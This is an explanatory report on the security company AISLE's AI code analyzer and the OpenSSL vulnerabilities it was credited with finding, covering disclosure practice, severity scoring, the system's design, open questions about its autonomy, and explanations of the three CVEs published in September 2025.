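# AISLE's autonomous analyzer and its OpenSSL record, 2025 to 2026

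## OpenSSL, its handling of vulnerabilities, and the company AISLE

AISLE is a computer-security company with offices in Prague and San Francisco. It develops an AI system, the "autonomous analyzer", that reads source code, reports suspected security flaws and proposes fixes. In August 2025 the company began running the analyzer on OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the internet relies on. OpenSSL's maintainers credited AISLE with finding three vulnerabilities that they published in September 2025 and all twelve in their release of 27 January 2026.

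A finding is a suspected flaw that a person or tool has flagged. It becomes a vulnerability only when the software's maintainers accept that it has security consequences, and it then normally gets a public identifier such as CVE-2025-15467 (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). AISLE uses "zero-day" to mean a vulnerability that the maintainers did not know about when they received the report. Others often use the term to imply that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, but AISLE does not.

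### What OpenSSL does and who depends on it

OpenSSL is an "open-source toolkit for SSL/TLS" (OpenSSL, 2026). TLS (Transport Layer Security), the successor to SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), is the protocol that secures the connection when a browser opens an https address. The browser and server agree on secret keys, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and both sides then encrypt what they send. Most of the toolkit is a library, meaning code that other programs call instead of including their own. The toolkit also has a command-line program, `openssl`, which administrators use to create keys, sign files and inspect certificates.

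Few developers write their own cryptographic code, because it is easy to get subtly wrong, and OpenSSL is free. AISLE (2026) said in a January 2026 press release that the library reaches more than 95% of IT organisations and is downloaded over 15 million times a year, but gave no source for either number. Downloads are also a poor measure of use because, as OpenSSL's *Security Policy* notes, many sites run a copy that came with their operating system. A flaw in OpenSSL can therefore be present in products whose owners don't know they contain the library.

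The wider public learned of this dependence in April 2014 through a vulnerability nicknamed Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160). TLS has a "heartbeat" feature that keeps an idle connection open by having one side send a short message and the other return it. OpenSSL did not check that the message was as long as its sender stated, so a server could reply with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, possibly including passwords or its private key. Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw about two years after it shipped.

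At the time of Heartbleed, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, with the rest of its income coming from contract work. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund backed by Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other large users of open-source software. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Outside researchers started reading the code much more closely. OpenSSL published its first security policy a few months after Heartbleed, SecurityWeek reported.

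This history is the reason a new flaw in OpenSSL attracts more notice than one in a neglected library. Anyone searching the older code in 2025 was going over ground that paid maintainers and a good many outsiders had covered for a decade. (The newer parts have had less of that attention.)

### From private report to public advisory

On 7 July 2026 Ying Dong reported a flaw to OpenSSL. Two days later Bhabani Sankar Das, who had found it independently, reported it too. Daniel Kubec wrote the fix. In late August, about seven weeks after the first report, OpenSSL (2026) published an advisory that named all three people and told users of five release series which version to install. OpenSSL handles most vulnerabilities in the library in roughly this way, though the rules for minor ones changed during 2026.

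The reporter sends each issue in a separate message to a private email address. The mail goes to the Security Response Team, whose members come from the OpenSSL Foundation, the OpenSSL Corporation and the wider group of developers who can approve changes. The team decides whether the finding is real and whether it falls within OpenSSL's threat model, the list of attacks the library is meant to withstand. The current policy excludes several classes, including attacks by someone on the same physical machine who observes side effects of the computation, faults in the processor, and flaws that only crash the command-line program. OpenSSL may still change its code in response to such a report, but it will not issue a CVE. In the past it sometimes did, so CVE counts from different years reflect slightly different rules.

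If the team accepts the finding, it rates the severity and assigns an identifier. The year in the identifier can differ from the year of publication. Ten of the twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL published in January 2026 have 2025 identifiers.

OpenSSL then prepares the fix, which may need adapting to code of different ages. The project maintains several release series (branches) side by side because users such as banks and router makers cannot move to the newest one every few months. The April 2026 release covered seven branches, from 3.6 down to 1.0.2. Fixes for 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 go only to customers with premium support contracts, and the 3.0 series has since reached the end of its public support, OpenSSL announced on its blog.

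Developers usually propose a change to OpenSSL as a public pull request, which other maintainers review before merging. The maintainers prepare fixes for serious vulnerabilities in private, because a public fix would show attackers where the flaw is while users are still running the old code. When a user on the project's mailing list asked about the forthcoming September 2025 release, Matt Caswell of OpenSSL replied that the fixes "are not in the git repository" and would become public the following week (Caswell and Mráz, 2025, *New OpenSSL Releases*).

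For anything above Low severity, OpenSSL usually sends details and patches two weeks before a release to certain organisations, chiefly those that produce operating systems, so that they can prepare their own updates. The public gets about one week's notice and far less information. On 20 January 2026, Tomáš Mráz (2026), the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, sent another message titled *New OpenSSL Releases*, which gave the version numbers, a four-hour release window on 27 January and the highest severity among the issues, which was High. Much of the correspondence with AISLE also went through him.

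OpenSSL publishes the fixed versions and the advisory together on the agreed day, in what is called the coordinated release. Each entry in the advisory summarizes the flaw and lists its likely impact, the affected versions, the reporters and the author of the fix. The project keeps the same information on its website. For example, the entry for CVE-2025-15469 in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists Stanislav Fort (Aisle Research) under "Found by" and Viktor Dukhovni, an OpenSSL developer, under "Fix developed by". Such an entry is good evidence of who reported a flaw, but it does not show how much of the search a machine did.

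OpenSSL changed how it handles Low-severity issues twice in 2026. A policy revision on 17 June, which Mráz (2026) described in *Address some of the issues with the security policy*, put them by default through the same private process as Moderate issues. Later in the year OpenSSL reversed this. Its developers now fix Low issues in public, announce them in a weekly summary and ship the fixes with the next scheduled release. Anyone following the record into late 2026 therefore has to look beyond the large coordinated releases to find Low issues.

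### Why two severity ratings can disagree

OpenSSL began in 2014 with three levels, Low, Moderate and High. It added Critical a year later. The reason, as OpenSSL's *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015) explains, had to do with those advance notices: they contained little beyond a date and the highest severity, and "High" covered such a wide range of problems, starting with denial of service, that readers could not tell how worried to be. (A denial-of-service flaw lets an attacker crash or stall a program, without stealing anything or taking control.)

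OpenSSL currently rates a flaw Critical if it affects common configurations and is likely to be exploitable, for example by letting an attacker steal a server's private keys remotely. High is for flaws that fall short of that, perhaps because fewer installations use the affected feature. Moderate includes flaws that can only cause denial of service and flaws in less common protocols. Low includes flaws that affect only the command-line program or that require several unlikely conditions at once.

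Most of the security industry uses a different scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System or CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score comes from a short questionnaire. Can an attacker reach the flaw over a network (AV)? Is the attack simple (AC)? Does it require an account (PR), or some action by the victim (UI)? How badly does it damage confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A)? Each answer has a fixed numerical value. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 of the standard combines them like this:

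Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If every question gets the worst answer, C, I and A are each 0.56, which makes the impact 5.87. The other four values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which makes the exploitability 3.89. The sum rounds up to a score of 9.8. If the attack also needs some action by the victim and the other answers stay the same, UI drops to 0.62 and the score to 8.8.

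The CVSS formula doesn't account for how many installations use the vulnerable feature. That may not matter much for an ordinary application, but OpenSSL is a large collection of features, and any one program uses only a few. The project says it doesn't use CVSS because the system "does not fully account for likelihood of a configuration being affected". The CVE records that OpenSSL supplies can carry its own one-word rating instead of a number. A record from June 2026, in the online copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, has only "Low" and a link to the security policy. Other bodies then calculate their own scores.

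Severity ratings for the same flaw do not always agree. OpenSSL rated CVE-2025-15467, the most serious of the January 2026 vulnerabilities, as High. The US standards agency NIST scored it 9.8, which is Critical in CVSS, according to a statement by AISLE quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026). The Linux distributor ALT lists it at 8.8 in an update notice, *ALT-PU-2026-12832-1* (ALT Linux, 2026). None of these ratings is necessarily wrong. The flaw is in code that reads a particular kind of encrypted message, and most programs that use OpenSSL probably never open such a message from a stranger. The higher score is a more useful warning for the few that do.

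OpenSSL's own ratings also depend on judgement, and people dispute them. In 2026 a security team at Okta publicised a denial-of-service problem under the name "HollowByte", and several press articles questioned how OpenSSL had assessed it. The project replied on its blog that the behaviour was real and that it had changed the code, but that the report had confused two quite different things.

### The flaws and components that recur

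Most of the vulnerabilities in AISLE's OpenSSL record are memory-handling errors. OpenSSL is written mainly in C, which leaves it to the programmer to check that data fits the space set aside for it.

| Kind of flaw | What the program does wrong | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | Reads memory outside the area that holds its data | A crash, or a leak of neighbouring data, as with Heartbleed |
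| Out-of-bounds write | Writes outside that area | A crash or damaged data, sometimes an attacker in control |
| Buffer overflow | Copies more data into a fixed space (a buffer) than it can hold, so that the excess overwrites what comes after | The same as for other out-of-bounds writes |
| NULL pointer dereference | Tries to use a memory address that is empty | Usually a crash |
| Use-after-free | Keeps using memory that it has already given back | A crash or damaged data, sometimes an attacker in control |
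| Double free | Gives the same piece of memory back twice | Damage to the program's record of which memory is free |
| Type confusion | Treats a value of one type as if it were another, such as a number as an address | A crash, or a read from the wrong place |
| Timing side-channel | Takes a different amount of time depending on a secret value | Someone who measures the time may work out the secret |

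Buffer overflows are considered most dangerous on the stack, where a program also stores the address of the instruction to return to after finishing a task. An attacker who can overwrite that address may be able to make the program run instructions the attacker chooses. This is called remote code execution if it works over a network.

Several of the flaws are in code that reads standard file and message formats. CMS, the Cryptographic Message Syntax, is a format for signed or encrypted messages, best known from secure email. It grew out of PKCS#7, an older format that OpenSSL still supports. PKCS#12 is a format for a file that holds a private key and its certificates, usually under a password; on Windows, these files often have the extension .pfx. To read any of the three formats, a program has to interpret a nested structure that someone else created, and one missing check on a length or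 type can make it malfunction. QUIC is a network protocol with built-in TLS encryption that carries the newest version of the web's HTTP. OpenSSL has supported QUIC only since version 3.2, so that code had had far fewer years of scrutiny than the rest when AISLE began its search.

### AISLE and its sale to Cohere

Three people founded AISLE. Ondřej Vlček, its chief executive, had run the Czech antivirus company Avast. Jaya Baloo had led information security at Avast and, before that, at the Dutch telecoms company KPN. Stanislav Fort, who led AISLE's research, had worked at the AI laboratories Anthropic and DeepMind.

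Evertiq's *Cohere to acquire AISLE to advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI* (2026) dates AISLE to 2024, while BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (2026) puts its launch "just a year ago", in autumn 2025. Both can be right if the company worked quietly before its public debut, and it was reporting flaws to OpenSSL by August 2025. Deschamps's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026) describes the company as split between San Francisco and Prague. Its headquarters and an engineering hub were in Prague, and by October 2026 it had about 50 full-time employees.

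Besides its OpenSSL findings, AISLE announced vulnerabilities in the video software FFmpeg and the network analyzer Wireshark during 2026. In October it claimed credit for 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities that the file-transfer tool curl fixed in a single release. AISLE's announcements also advertise its product. On the page presenting its twelve January findings, an invitation to see what the system can find "in your own code" appears above the text. For the OpenSSL work, at least, readers can compare the company's claims with advisories it did not write.

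On 15 October 2026 Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models for businesses and governments, said it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE. Cohere presented the purchase as part of its business in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that customers can run on their own infrastructure and under their own control. The same day, AISLE's founders published a post about joining Cohere.

Cohere announced on 13 November 2026 that the deal had closed but did not disclose the price, as BetaKit noted in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). Vlček will head a new division, Cohere Cyber, and Baloo becomes Cohere's chief information security officer. Fort becomes vice president for AI security and will also join the group that trains Cohere's models. Prague will be Cohere's global centre for AI cybersecurity.

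## What AISLE has disclosed about how the analyzer works

AISLE sells the analyzer and keeps its code private. Public information about it comes from press releases, blog posts, product pages, a conference talk and a few interviews, nearly all of it from the company's founders or employees. On its home page, *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software*, AISLE attributes a remark about its "historically unusual" share of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities to the security writer Bruce Schneier, but Schneier was quoting *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, a February 2026 post by AISLE's Fort.

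Fort has said that the twelve January findings came from the system roughly as it was in mid-autumn 2025. Most of the fuller accounts of the system are from 2026, after AISLE had changed it, so they may only partly fit the version that searched OpenSSL.

AISLE calls the product a "cyber reasoning system". SecurityWeek's *AISLE Emerges From Stealth With AI-Based Reasoning System to Remediate Vulnerabilities* traces the term to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in which the US defence research agency DARPA had programs find, exploit and patch flaws in real time. In its launch announcement, AISLE (2025) said that the system "autonomously identifies, triages, and remediates" flaws. Triage means determining which findings are real and which of those matter.

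### From scanning to pull requests

AISLE has said least about the search itself. In November 2026 it advertised "thousands of agents" that work in parallel across a customer's code, the outside packages that code relies on and its overall design. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as code search. In October 2025 SecurityWeek reported that the analyzer can recognise problems other than simple coding mistakes, such as missing authentication or faulty business logic.

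In a podcast interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE*, Jaya Baloo said that AISLE gives its agents different roles and links them in a chain, and that they don't all start from the same point. The system also includes conventional software, which, unlike a language model, gives the same answer every time.

These disclosures don't explain how the analyzer divides up a library as large as OpenSSL, how much code an agent sees at once, or what determines which functions it examines first. Anthropic, by contrast, has said that it first asks its model Claude to rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then starts with the highest-rated files, as Fort noted in *System Over Model*.

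Trizna's *How AISLE Unifies Detection and Remediation at Scale* gives a worked example of triage, though not one involving OpenSSL. A customer's application contained an outdated package for unpacking archives. The package had a known flaw from 2021 with a CVSS score of 8.1, and another company's scanner had marked it as critical. AISLE's agents first looked for signs of attacks and found working exploit code in circulation and a public forecast that put the likelihood of exploitation at 85%. They then found that the application ran the vulnerable code in only one place, while rebuilding a component, and only on a file downloaded from a trusted site. Based on these findings, a scoring agent gave the flaw a low priority score of 1.5.

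An undiscovered flaw in OpenSSL gives a system much less information to work with. It has no CVE record or known history of attacks, and whether an attacker can reach it depends on thousands of other programs that call the library. AISLE's posts about the January and April 2026 findings don't include a similar step-by-step account of triage for any of those flaws.

Verification follows triage, and can mean checking that a flaw is real or that a fix works. AISLE has been clearer about how it checks fixes. Vlček told SecurityWeek that a "Verifier Agent" can build an isolated copy of the software with the proposed patch applied and test it. In Trizna's example, the agent ran the application's own tests and would have revised the patch if any had failed. They all passed, but Trizna called the test suite "humble", and a test suite can only catch breakages that somebody thought to test for.

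Baloo told Bressers little about how the analyzer checks flaws, saying only that agents re-examine each finding sceptically and validate it before the system proposes a change. AISLE says the reports it sent to OpenSSL before the January release contained "complete reproduction steps", which would have let the maintainers test the findings themselves.

AISLE announced additions to this stage on 14 October 2026, in a product note by Jiri Tuma titled *Rolling Out in October: Prove It, Fix It, Block It*. AISLE's summary of the note lists "proof of exploitability" and "memory-safety proofs" among the new features. To prove that a flaw is exploitable, a tool has to show that an attacker could reach it and do some harm. A memory-safety proof usually does the opposite, using mathematical reasoning to establish that a piece of code can't read or write outside its own memory, whatever data it receives.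 Neither feature helps explain the January record, which was nine months old when AISLE announced them. Fort has also said that AISLE found the twelve without formal methods, the family of techniques that includes such proofs, though it added some afterwards.

AISLE says the system also writes patches. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, a post about the April 2026 release, Fort says that where OpenSSL lists an AISLE researcher under "Fix developed by", the AI generated the patch and the maintainers accepted it as it was or with minor changes. The post credits one April fix to "AISLE's AI system" but describes another vulnerability as "discovered and fixed by" Igor Morgenstern, an AISLE researcher. It is unclear whether Morgenstern wrote that patch or submitted one the system had written.

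The last stage, review of pull requests, is the only one that outsiders can watch. Maintainers start a review by tagging the analyzer's account in a comment on a proposed change. AISLE says that research, triage and remediation agents then investigate the change and recommend a fix, with reasons. OpenSSL's developers use the analyzer this way in public, so anyone can read its suggestions and what the developers thought of them.

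### Which AI models it uses

Fort described AISLE's analyzer in April 2026 as a "multi-model system", and two months later, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, wrote that it uses "widely available models". Fort argues that the system around the models matters more than any one model.

Baloo told Bressers that AISLE keeps a private collection of flaws it has found and measures how well different models detect them. The company runs similar comparisons for other tasks, including writing code, and the results can also guide further training of a model for a particular job, Baloo said. Baloo called these tests a prime piece of the company's intellectual property, which is presumably why AISLE hasn't published them.

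AISLE has disclosed little about which models it uses. *Jagged Capabilities Defy Smooth Scaling*, a third party's summary of one of Fort's posts, reports that AISLE has used Anthropic's models and has not always found them the best, but it doesn't specify when or on which project.

By November 2026, AISLE offered to run its code audits with either its own "optimized" models or a model the customer supplied. Two companies using the analyzer may therefore be running rather different systems, and both may differ from the one AISLE used to search OpenSSL in 2025.

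### Nano-analyzer, the part anyone can read

In April 2026 AISLE published the full code of a much simpler scanner called nano-analyzer. Fort wanted to find out whether cheap models could discover real flaws if a program simply showed them every file in a project, without any hint of where to look. It consists of one file of about 1,700 lines in the programming language Python, and it works in three stages:

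1. A model writes a short security briefing on each source file: what the code does, where outside data enters, and which buffers have a fixed size.
2. The model reads the file again with the briefing beside it and lists suspected flaws.
3. A sceptical reviewer, also a model, challenges each finding over several rounds. It can search the rest of the project for evidence, such as a check elsewhere that makes the flaw harmless. An arbiter then makes the final decision.

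By default, every stage uses GPT-5.4-nano, which was OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Each surviving finding gets a confidence score, which is the share of review rounds that found it valid. A finding judged valid in four of five rounds scores 80%, but this doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the flaw is real. The same model does every review and is given the earlier arguments, so five reviews provide much less evidence than five independent ones would.

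AISLE acknowledges the scanner's limits in its documentation, *Nano-analyzer*, which describes the program as a research prototype and warns users to check every finding by hand. The prompts favour memory errors in C and C++. The scanner can miss entire classes of flaw, including logic errors, cryptographic mistakes and race conditions (flaws that depend on the order in which operations happen to run). Because it scans each file separately, it will probably also miss problems that arise only from interactions between files.

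Its largest published trial was on the kernel, or core, of the free operating system FreeBSD. The program scanned roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic triage, but many of them were wrong. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-scoring findings more closely, using AI coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed at least one by the time Fort wrote about the trial. All of that weekend's work, including a scan of a second operating system and tests of six models, cost less than $100 in model fees.

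OpenSSL was harder for the scanner, which reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had found there by January. For the published test, Fort chose CVE-2025-11187, the one the scanner detected most reliably. The default model found it in one of three runs, and the larger GPT-5.4 found it in all three. Some of the 15 were not found by any model, and Fort expected this approach to miss many of AISLE's more complicated finds.

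An outside test points to the same weakness that Fort ran into with FreeBSD. The blogger clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer with models on a local machine. They could detect a known FreeBSD flaw but also produced many false alarms. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code reduced the false alarms from 30 to 5 and kept the real flaw.

The commercial system's agents can work through a problem in many steps and look across a whole codebase, and the system tests its results and writes patches. Nano-analyzer never runs the code it reads, doesn't decide where to look next and proposes no fixes. Its source code is a useful introduction to the general method, in which one model suggests flaws and others try to refute them, but nobody could use it to repeat the OpenSSL search.

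### How much of the work was autonomous

Fort described the OpenSSL work as autonomous from the start, crediting "AISLE's autonomous system" with the three discoveries in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025). He was more careful in the January press release, saying that "All 12 vulnerabilities were discovered by AI and validated by our research team" (AISLE). Both statements can be true if the system did some parts of the work autonomously and not others.

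People chose the target. Fort has said that humans pick the projects and then supervise and improve the system, but don't do the discovering.

AISLE claims that the search is fully autonomous. Nothing in the public record contradicts this, but the only evidence for it is the company's word. OpenSSL's developers can't settle the question, because they first hear of a flaw when the report arrives. They credit people, such as Fort for CVE-2025-15467 in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.3*. In January, AISLE thanked four employees, including Fort, for "contributing to these discoveries", but didn't explain what each had contributed. A named credit doesn't show how much the analyzer did. Somebody has to send the report and answer questions about it even if the analyzer worked out the flaw completely, and the credit could be the same if the analyzer had only pointed to a suspicious function and an expert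 had worked out the rest.

People helped confirm the findings. Baloo told Bressers that AISLE was "very skeptical of our own results" when it began this work, and that it added human checks on top of the automated triage. The OpenSSL search was among the company's earliest, so those checks presumably applied to it. OpenSSL's maintainers then assessed the findings themselves, and AISLE described their knowledge of the code as "essential for validating findings".

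AISLE's staff dealt with the maintainers. Fort says they also reviewed the reports and patches for prominent projects by hand, and that this review seldom changed anything. AISLE hasn't said whether the system drafted the reports or people wrote them from its output.

AISLE says that OpenSSL directly adopted the analyzer's patches for five of the twelve vulnerabilities, and that its proposals "informed" the maintainers' fixes for the others. The maintainers approved all of this code before it went into OpenSSL. Human approval is also a normal part of the commercial product. *Find and Fix Vulnerabilities with AI, at Enterprise Scale*, another AISLE page for customers, describes a log that runs from the first detection to a "human-approved pull request" with named approvers. Vlček told SecurityWeek that customers decide how much control to keep, so how autonomously the product runs depends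 partly on the customer.

In the February post, Fort suggested asking anyone who makes claims of this kind: does the system handle everything from discovery to a tested patch, "or are humans still doing the hard parts?" The question applies to AISLE too, and which parts were hard depends on what the analyzer produced. Checking a short list of well-argued findings would have been a modest job. But if the analyzer produced thousands of plausible findings, the hard part was picking out the fifteen or so that mattered, and readers would need to know whether software or people did that.

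### What AISLE has not published

Some developers of similar tools have released enough for others to check their work. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that combines conventional code analysis with language models. The software is also public, so other researchers can run it on code of their choice and count its mistakes. Researchers lack several basic facts about AISLE's search of OpenSSL.

AISLE hasn't named the models it ran on OpenSSL in 2025. Fort pointed out that all the January findings predate Anthropic's February 2026 announcement about Claude Opus 4.6, but that leaves many candidates. Without the names, nobody can test how many of the flaws a different system would find with the same models. It is also impossible to tell whether AISLE found more in January than in September because it had improved its software, switched to better models or searched for longer.

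AISLE also has not disclosed what the search cost. It advertises vulnerability discovery that is ten times more cost-efficient than Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. When AISLE made this claim in June 2026, The Next Web noted that nobody had independently verified it and that the comparison was hard to assess because Mythos was not commercially available. The cost of the OpenSSL search would suggest whether a volunteer project could afford to examine its own code this way, and how easily an attacker could. The $100 that Fort spent on nano-analyzer can't be used to estimate that cost, because nano-analyzer misses most of the flaws in question.

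The number of raw findings is also missing. OpenSSL's advisories list the reports that became vulnerabilities. AISLE adds six problems that never received CVEs because the maintainers fixed them before the code was released. Neither source gives the number of findings that AISLE discarded or of reports that OpenSSL rejected. Fifteen accepted vulnerabilities would be a much better result from twenty reports than from two thousand, especially for the maintainers who had to read them.

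With those numbers, one could calculate how often the analyzer was wrong. AISLE has published differing accuracy figures, none of them for OpenSSL alone. In their conference talk *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, Krivka and Vlcek (2026) put false positives below 5% across the company's open-source work. Baloo told Bressers that the rate was zero or perhaps 1% for reports sent to maintainers. In November 2026, AISLE advertised a "91% true positive rate" on real-world code.

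That last phrase is ambiguous. In statistics, the true positive rate is the share of all real flaws that a test detects:

True positive rate = real flaws detected ÷ (real flaws detected + real flaws missed)

AISLE can hardly mean this, because nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered in real software. It probably means the share of its findings that turn out to be correct, which statisticians call precision:

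Precision = correct findings ÷ (correct findings + false alarms)

On that reading, 9% of the findings are wrong, compared with Baloo's 1%. Both figures could be accurate if they describe different stages of the process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search yields 1,000 raw findings and automated triage keeps 100, of which 91 are real and 9 are false. The product's precision is then 91%. If employees remove 8 of the false findings and send the other 92 to maintainers, only about 1% of the reports are wrong. In this example, the employees' review accounts for the entire drop from 9% to 1%, and neither percentage counts the 900 findings that triage discarded.

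AISLE also counts ordinary bugs. Baloo said the company considered filtering them out before reporting but decided to report them because small errors can add up and cause problems in later versions. A report may therefore be correct without describing a vulnerability, so a low rate of false alarms is weak evidence of how many reports had security consequences.

Finally, AISLE hasn't said how many hours its employees spent reviewing findings from OpenSSL. That figure would do the most to clarify what "validated by our research team" means. An afternoon per vulnerability would suggest that the analyzer did most of the work, while several weeks would suggest that it mainly helped experts do theirs. In the second case, a company that bought the product without having such experts could expect poorer results.

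## The three vulnerabilities published in September 2025

AISLE reported its first OpenSSL vulnerability on 9 August 2025 and two more by 18 August. OpenSSL published all three on 30 September in an advisory that covered no others.

| CVE | Flaw | OpenSSL severity | Reported | Release series fixed | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9230 | Wrong length check in the decryption of password-protected CMS messages | Moderate | 9 August | Seven (3.5, 3.4, 3.3, 3.2, 3.0, 1.1.1, 1.0.2) | Over 15 years |
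| CVE-2025-9231 | Timing side-channel in SM2 signatures on 64-bit ARM processors | Moderate | 18 August | Four (3.5, 3.4, 3.3, 3.2) | About 2 years |
| CVE-2025-9232 | Missing end marker on a string in the HTTP client | Low | 16 August | Five (3.5, 3.4, 3.3, 3.2, 3.0) | About 1 year |

The ages are AISLE's. Everything else in the table comes from the advisory by OpenSSL (2025).

### From first report to publication

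In October 2025 Fort wrote that the analyzer had identified the three flaws between 9 and 16 August, and that AISLE had reported each of them within hours. According to the advisory, however, the SM2 report reached OpenSSL on 18 August, two days after that period. The report included a proof of concept, so perhaps the analyzer flagged the code by Saturday the 16th and someone spent the weekend taking measurements.

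Fort dates the CVE identifiers to 20 August. At least two of them were reserved that day, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9230* (2025) and AISLE's *CVE-2025-9231*. (MITRE is the American non-profit that runs the CVE list.) The maintainers therefore took no more than two days to decide that the SM2 report deserved an identifier.

OpenSSL's developers recorded their fixes for all three flaws within 34 minutes of one another on the evening of 11 September. The Linux company Red Hat knew of the first flaw by 17 September, when it opened *Bug 2396054 (CVE-2025-9230)* (2025) with a deadline of 30 September. That fits OpenSSL's practice of giving makers of operating systems about two weeks' notice. The public learned of the flaws on 30 September, 52 days after AISLE's first report.

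Only the length-check flaw, CVE-2025-9230, affected all seven release branches that AISLE says received the fixes. The code behind the other two flaws was too recent to be in the oldest series. OpenSSL's release announcement (2025) lists CVE-2025-9230 as the only vulnerability fixed in the new versions of 1.1.1 and 1.0.2.

### CVE-2025-9230: a length check with the wrong sign

CMS lets a sender protect a message with a password. The sender's program encrypts the message with a random key, then encrypts ("wraps") that key with a second key derived from the password. To read the message, the recipient's program must first unwrap the random key.

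The first byte of the unwrapped data gives the length of the key, K. The next three bytes help the program detect a wrong password, and the key follows, sometimes with padding after it. Before copying the key, the program should check that the four leading bytes and the K-byte key fit within the block's total length of N bytes.

OpenSSL's code rejected the block if

N < K − 4

The old check compares the right two lengths, but it subtracts the four bytes at the front instead of adding them. Suppose the block has 32 bytes and the key's stated length is 30. The program needs 34 bytes, so it should reject the block. But the old check rejects a block only if it is shorter than 26 bytes (30 − 4), so this one passes.

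With a stated length of 24, the block is big enough and passes, as it should. Ordinary messages have accurate lengths, so they all get through and the recipient sees nothing unusual. A developer could run any number of tests on well-formed messages without discovering the mistake. The corrected condition rejects the block if

N < 4 + K

Dukhovni's (2025) patch, *kek_unwrap_key(): Fix incorrect check of unwrapped key size*, changes that one line. Dukhovni noted that the old check was off by 8 bytes, the difference between subtracting 4 and adding 4, and that the program could read up to 8 bytes too far and write up to 4 bytes too far.

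Fort's account of the same line is less accurate. A comment in it gives both the excess read and the excess write as 4 bytes or fewer, and Fort writes that the check "could underflow and accept invalid lengths". Underflow happens when a subtraction goes below zero and the computer treats the result as an enormous positive number. Here that could only happen with a key shorter than four bytes, and N would then be smaller than that number, so the program would *reject* the block. Only the sign causes the dangerous cases. AISLE still found a real flaw and proposed a sound correction, but the patch is a better guide to the flaw than Fort's account.

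According to the advisory, the excess read could crash a program, and the excess write could corrupt memory, which might let an attacker run code. OpenSSL still rated the vulnerability Moderate because it considered a successful attack unlikely and because password-based encryption in CMS is "very rarely used". Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9230* gives the same rating for the same reasons.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a CVSS score of 7.5 (High) to the flaw's record at MITRE. The score consists of about 3.9 for exploitability, the maximum, and 3.6 for impact. CISA rated an attack as easier than OpenSSL did, but it rated the impact as less severe because it counted only a crash and left out the possible memory corruption.

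The flaw probably also lasted so long because so few people use password-based encryption in CMS. Fort traces it to late 2009, so it was over four years old when Heartbleed prompted reviews of the library, and it remained for another eleven years. BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of OpenSSL, didn't have the flaw because Google removed password-based CMS encryption when it created the offshoot, according to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2025). The other two flaws entered OpenSSL only after the split, so BoringSSL never had them either.

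Products can contain the faulty line even if they never open a password-protected CMS message. MITRE's entry includes a Siemens list, last updated in May 2026, of affected industrial network switches and factory controllers. Owners of these devices have an update to consider even if nothing in the factory uses the feature.

In the advisory, OpenSSL credits Fort and Dukhovni jointly for the fix. Fort wrote that OpenSSL adopted the logic of AISLE's patch and reworded it for clarity. Dukhovni's patch doesn't mention AISLE, but a correction this short leaves little room for two independent solutions, and the joint credit seems fair.

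### CVE-2025-9231: signatures whose timing depended on a secret

SM2 is a Chinese standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, used for signatures among other things. Signing a message with it requires calculating modular inverses. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The numbers in SM2 are far larger, and some depend on the private key. The calculation should therefore take the same time whatever the numbers are, or its timing could reveal the key.

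OpenSSL's version of SM2 for 64-bit ARM processors broke this rule. Its inversion routine repeatedly halved even numbers and subtracted the smaller of two numbers from the larger, and the number of steps depended on the starting values. OpenSSL 3.2, released in November 2023, introduced the routine as part of a set of optimisations. That date is consistent with AISLE's figure of about two years.

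The signatures were correct, so no test that checked them could have failed, and there was no missing check for a reviewer to spot. To see the flaw, a reviewer had to know that secret values reach the routine and ask how long it takes to run. A developer working on an ordinary Intel or AMD computer would never have run this version of the code, because OpenSSL doesn't include it in builds for those processors. However, cryptographers have known about timing attacks since the 1990s, and branches that depend on secret numbers are among the first things a specialist looks for.

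Few systems were exposed, because OpenSSL did not directly support SM2 certificates in TLS. An organisation had to add them through a custom provider, a plug-in module that supplies extra algorithms. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9231* adds that an attacker would need very precise measurements and a specialised set-up. Nobody showed that the attack worked from start to finish. AISLE measured a timing signal but, according to the advisory, did not try to recover a key over a network. Fort called this a proof of concept "demonstrating a potential for remote exploitability", which is accurate if one reads "potential" strictly.

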